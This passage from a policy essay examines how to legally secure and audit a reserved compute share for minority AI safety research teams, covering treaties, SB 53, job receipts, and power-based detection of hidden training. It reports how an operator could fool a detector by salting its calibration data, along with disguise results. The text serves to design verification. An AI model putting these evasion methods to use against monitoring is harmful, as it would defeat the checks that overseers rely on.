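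Stopping the flagship run is a drastic response to missing chips, and the 14 days give the project time to repair an accidental fault such as a broken cooling system. If the whole reserve were unavailable for those 14 days, the teams would lose 16.8 million chip-hours. The project could make up the loss in another 14 days by doubling the teams' allocation, which would take a tenth of the flagship's chips.

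### Who could complain, and to whom

A promise of compute could take several legal forms, and they differ most in who could complain about a breach.

| Legal form | Who could complain | To whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty between states | Member states, and others only if the treaty names them | A tribunal or council that the treaty sets up | Researchers may need a government to take up their case |
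| Statute | A regulator, and private parties if the law allows it | National courts | A later legislature can repeal it |
| Company charter or public-benefit duty | Mainly shareholders | A court that hears company cases | Directors have wide discretion |
| Contract with an outside institute | The institute, and the teams if the contract names them | A court or arbitrator | The usual remedy is money |
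| Published safety framework | In California, the attorney general | State courts | The company can revise the framework |

An international project would naturally be set up by treaty, but researchers normally have no rights under a treaty unless it gives them some, and the Space Station's agreements give users none. The illustrative article therefore names the institute and the teams as parties that may bring claims.

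A statute could let researchers sue in ordinary courts. American federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which a team that had lost its chips could probably do, but a member of the public who feared misaligned AI probably couldn't. A statute would suit a national project better than an international one, since one country's court would have trouble giving orders about chips in another.

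Company law mostly protects investors. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its mission only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed and this is less, $2 million worth. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. A board that moved chips from agent foundations to the flagship run would pass that test easily. A specific percentage in the charter would be harder to dispute, but the board and shareholders could vote to remove it. The researchers still could not sue unless they held shares.

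A contract lets an institute complain in its own name. It should make the return of the compute the remedy for a breach, because courts often award money instead. The 108 million chip-hours that the teams lost in the earlier 90-day seizure example would rent for $162 million to $324 million. That sum would be generous compensation if an outside market still existed, but if the project controlled every large cluster, the teams would have nowhere to spend it.

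### SB 53 and the White House Accord

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Such frameworks were previously voluntary. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance. A company that promised a share of compute in its framework and then withheld the chips would risk a penalty. OpenAI made its compute promise in 2023, before the law took effect.

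The protection would still be weak. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover topics such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but not how much compute researchers receive. A company could leave the promise out, or argue that a promise about research chips is not one of the safety protocols the law covers. It could also remove the promise later, if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. At the rental prices used earlier, 50,000 chips cost that much every 7 to 13 hours. Even if a court treated each day as a separate violation, a company could pay the maximum and still gain from keeping the chips, which would be worth $1.8 million to $3.6 million a day.

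SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A control researcher would probably qualify more easily than a theorist. An international organisation might escape the whole law by claiming immunity from California's courts.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, has less legal force than SB 53. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating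 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

As Gan notes, the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. A company could choose to add a compute share to its internal controls, and the internal team, auditor and board committee could then check it. But if the company provided less than that share, a minority team could only rely on the board committee choosing to act.

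A treaty combined with a contract looks strongest for a joint project. The treaty would fix the institute's share of compute, and a contract under it would let the institute demand that share without waiting for a government to act. A statute in the host country could then require local courts to enforce an arbitrator's decision. To remove the guarantee, the leadership would have to change all three.

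### Checking an allocation step by step

Early papers on governing compute were optimistic about measuring it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is easy to quantify, and Gan cites another 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues for the claim that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's job is training or inference. Later work supports much of this but also shows where a dishonest operator could cheat. An auditor would have to make four checks to determine whether a minority team had received its compute.

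The auditor would first calculate the chip-hours owed, then compare them with the hours in the scheduler's log. A million chips running for a 30-day month supply 720 million chip-hours, so a 5 percent reserve is 36 million. If faults disable 5 percent of all the chips, the project owes 34.2 million. The log should already exist, since *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) judges that frontier companies probably track compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs. It finds that sorting the compute by use is harder.

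The auditor would then have to find out what kind of work the chips were doing, because the leadership might run part of its flagship training on chips logged as idle or as answering the team's queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that numerical precision, which some people expect to be higher in training, is probably not a reliable way to tell training from inference. It considers changes to the weights in memory more promising, because training keeps updating them, but it expects a working method to take up to three years.

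Measuring a chip's electricity use offers a way to check what it is running without relying on the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector learned the patterns of idling and inference, with no examples of training. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among inference jobs, the detector caught them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

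The same experiment showed that an operator can make the detector miss hidden training by adding a little training to the recording that sets the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training, in eighteen five-second samples, to about 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to make it miss one form of hidden training. The detector still caught ordinary training and raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to work in a quick test. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

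A cheaper meter on the whole building may also work. Synchronous training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. However, all the power readings were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm.

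These meters would show training on chips that should be idle, but not whose training it is. If a minority team is supposed to be retraining a model and the leadership uses the team's chips to train a different one, the power readings may look much the same, so the auditor also has to examine job records.

Each record should show who submitted the job, which code and model it used, and when it ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator combines receipts for individual jobs to prove what the chips did not do. If receipts for the minority teams' own jobs account for every hour on the reserved chips, no time is left for hidden work. The auditor could rerun a random sample of jobs to check the receipts. If 5 percent of the jobs were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false job about 95 percent of the time.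 If only 1 percent were false, the auditor would need to rerun about 300 for the same chance of finding one.

The last check is whether the team controlled its own work. Suppose a research director lets a control team keep its 10,000 chips but tells it which experiments to run. The meters and job records would look right. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to interview the researchers about who chose the experiments, whether anyone had refused or changed their plans, and who could cancel a job.

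### What the minority team can see for itself

People enforcing a treaty to limit AI have to find violations that nobody present wants to report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such treaties, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five protect whistleblowers. A compute guarantee has an advantage over all of these because the people it protects use the chips every day. A team notices the same afternoon if its jobs don't start, its newest model is missing or its manager has taken over its experiments. The team could also be present when the recording used to calibrate a power detector is made, to make sure nobody adds 90 seconds of training to it.

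The team can't see whether the project has understated the total used to calculate its 5 percent, but outsiders can help check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding one site of that size would make the reserve 500 chips, or 1 percent, too small. To take away one team's 10,000 chips, the project would have to hide 200,000, which would need about 200 megawatts. Renting chips under another company's name would be a better way to cheat, so the article also covers chips that the project controls but does not own.

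A team's reports can also be unreliable. A team wants more compute, so it may blame a failed experiment on missing chips, and meter readings would help the auditor reject a false complaint. A team may stay silent out of fear, as some OpenAI employees had reason to do when their shares were at stake, so the institute should employ the researchers itself. Teams can't report on agendas that were never admitted to the reserve, so the institute should publish how many applications it rejected in each field.

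### Why governments might pay for the checks

Governments that make a wider agreement on AI may want to verify safety research for their own reasons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier development. Each could secretly resume, and the other must discover this in time to respond. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later could catch up faster. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumes two years later.

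The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to that time. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement, so the agreement would no longer hold. If the countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, a pause becomes safer and so more valuable to both, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. This benefit remains as long as verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

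The dates depend heavily on assumed inputs. When Gan replaces the governments' assumed view of the risks with the much higher risk of a race in the underlying scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Like Gan's model of a single laboratory, this model doesn't distinguish between alignment agendas. But if inspectors were already counting safety compute, asking which team controlled it would take little extra effort.

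### If the majority ignores the text

No charter wording can stop a leadership that has most of the votes and controls the buildings from taking the chips. But the members have four main ways to make the chips harder to take, a breach easier to notice and the consequences more severe.

Physical custody is the most direct way to enforce the guarantee. Forethought's draft puts half the compute outside the United States, so the reserve could occupy a tenth of that half, in a separate building of about 50 megawatts in the Netherlands or Japan. The host country would control the police and the electricity supply, which matters because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The draft also lets member countries buy frontier chips, so a member could own the reserve.

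A separate building protects only the chips already inside it. If the project stopped sending new ones, the reserve's share would shrink as the project grew, as with OpenAI's fixed promise. The host government could also take the chips. If the treaty required the institute's consent for any transfer, taking them would breach it, but a determined government could do so anyway. The weights of a new model would still have to come from the main programme.

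Custody would give the teams less freedom under a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips and banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a team with 10,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days, compared with nearly eight years for the Intelsat draft's threshold. The team could still run and probe existing models, but it could not test a new training method at anywhere near the flagship's scale.

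Automatic delivery would let the reserve grow with the project. The project's contract with its chip supplier could require the supplier to send one chip in every twenty to the reserve before delivering the others to the main sites. Software could copy each checkpoint to the teams' secure cluster as soon as the teams were entitled to it. A lock on the reserved chips could accept only jobs that the institute had signed. If the project's leadership seized the chips, it could then switch them off but not immediately use them, though an expert with physical access might eventually defeat the lock. The leadership could also cancel the contract or rewrite the software, but it would have to give an order that other people could see and refuse.

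Publishing breaches is the weakest protection on its own. The reports of OpenAI's shortfall came only after the company had disbanded the team. A monthly report would come early enough to act on. If the flagship run takes the whole reserve, it lasts about 82 days, so an auditor who visited once a quarter could miss it entirely, while a monthly report would reveal it with at least 50 days left. Someone who reads the report would still need the power to respond.

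Member states have some of that power. Four of the nine founding members could refuse to unlock the next model's weights. Forethought also proposes kill switches in the data centres, available to the leadership of every founding member, though the draft treaty doesn't include them. Using a kill switch would be a disproportionate response to a dispute over the reserve. The project's director would know that a Dutch prime minister, for example, would be unlikely to shut down a million chips to recover 50,000 for interpretability research.

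Gan's model has the same difficulty. At the risk levels the scenario assumes, the leading country would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Smaller penalties are more believable. Taking the whole reserve saves the flagship run about eight days. If a breach led to a 30-day stop, the leadership would lose by cheating whenever the chance of being caught and stopped was above 27 percent. That chance should be much higher when the team itself can report the missing chips, and a ten-day stop might then be enough.

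Someone still has to carry out the 30-day stop. The founding members could set unlocked weights to lock again every month unless at least six of them renewed their approval. Four members could then stop the run by doing nothing, which is easier for a nervous government than using a kill switch. But four members could also threaten to stop the run to win concessions on an unrelated issue, so the treaty should allow them to refuse renewal only after the auditor has confirmed a breach.

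If the leadership were willing to use force against other members, those members would have much more serious problems than protecting a research reserve. Separate custody would still be useful for a while, because the minority teams would have 50,000 chips and the last checkpoint they had received. If that model contained the flaw they suspected, they could keep looking for it without the leadership's permission.
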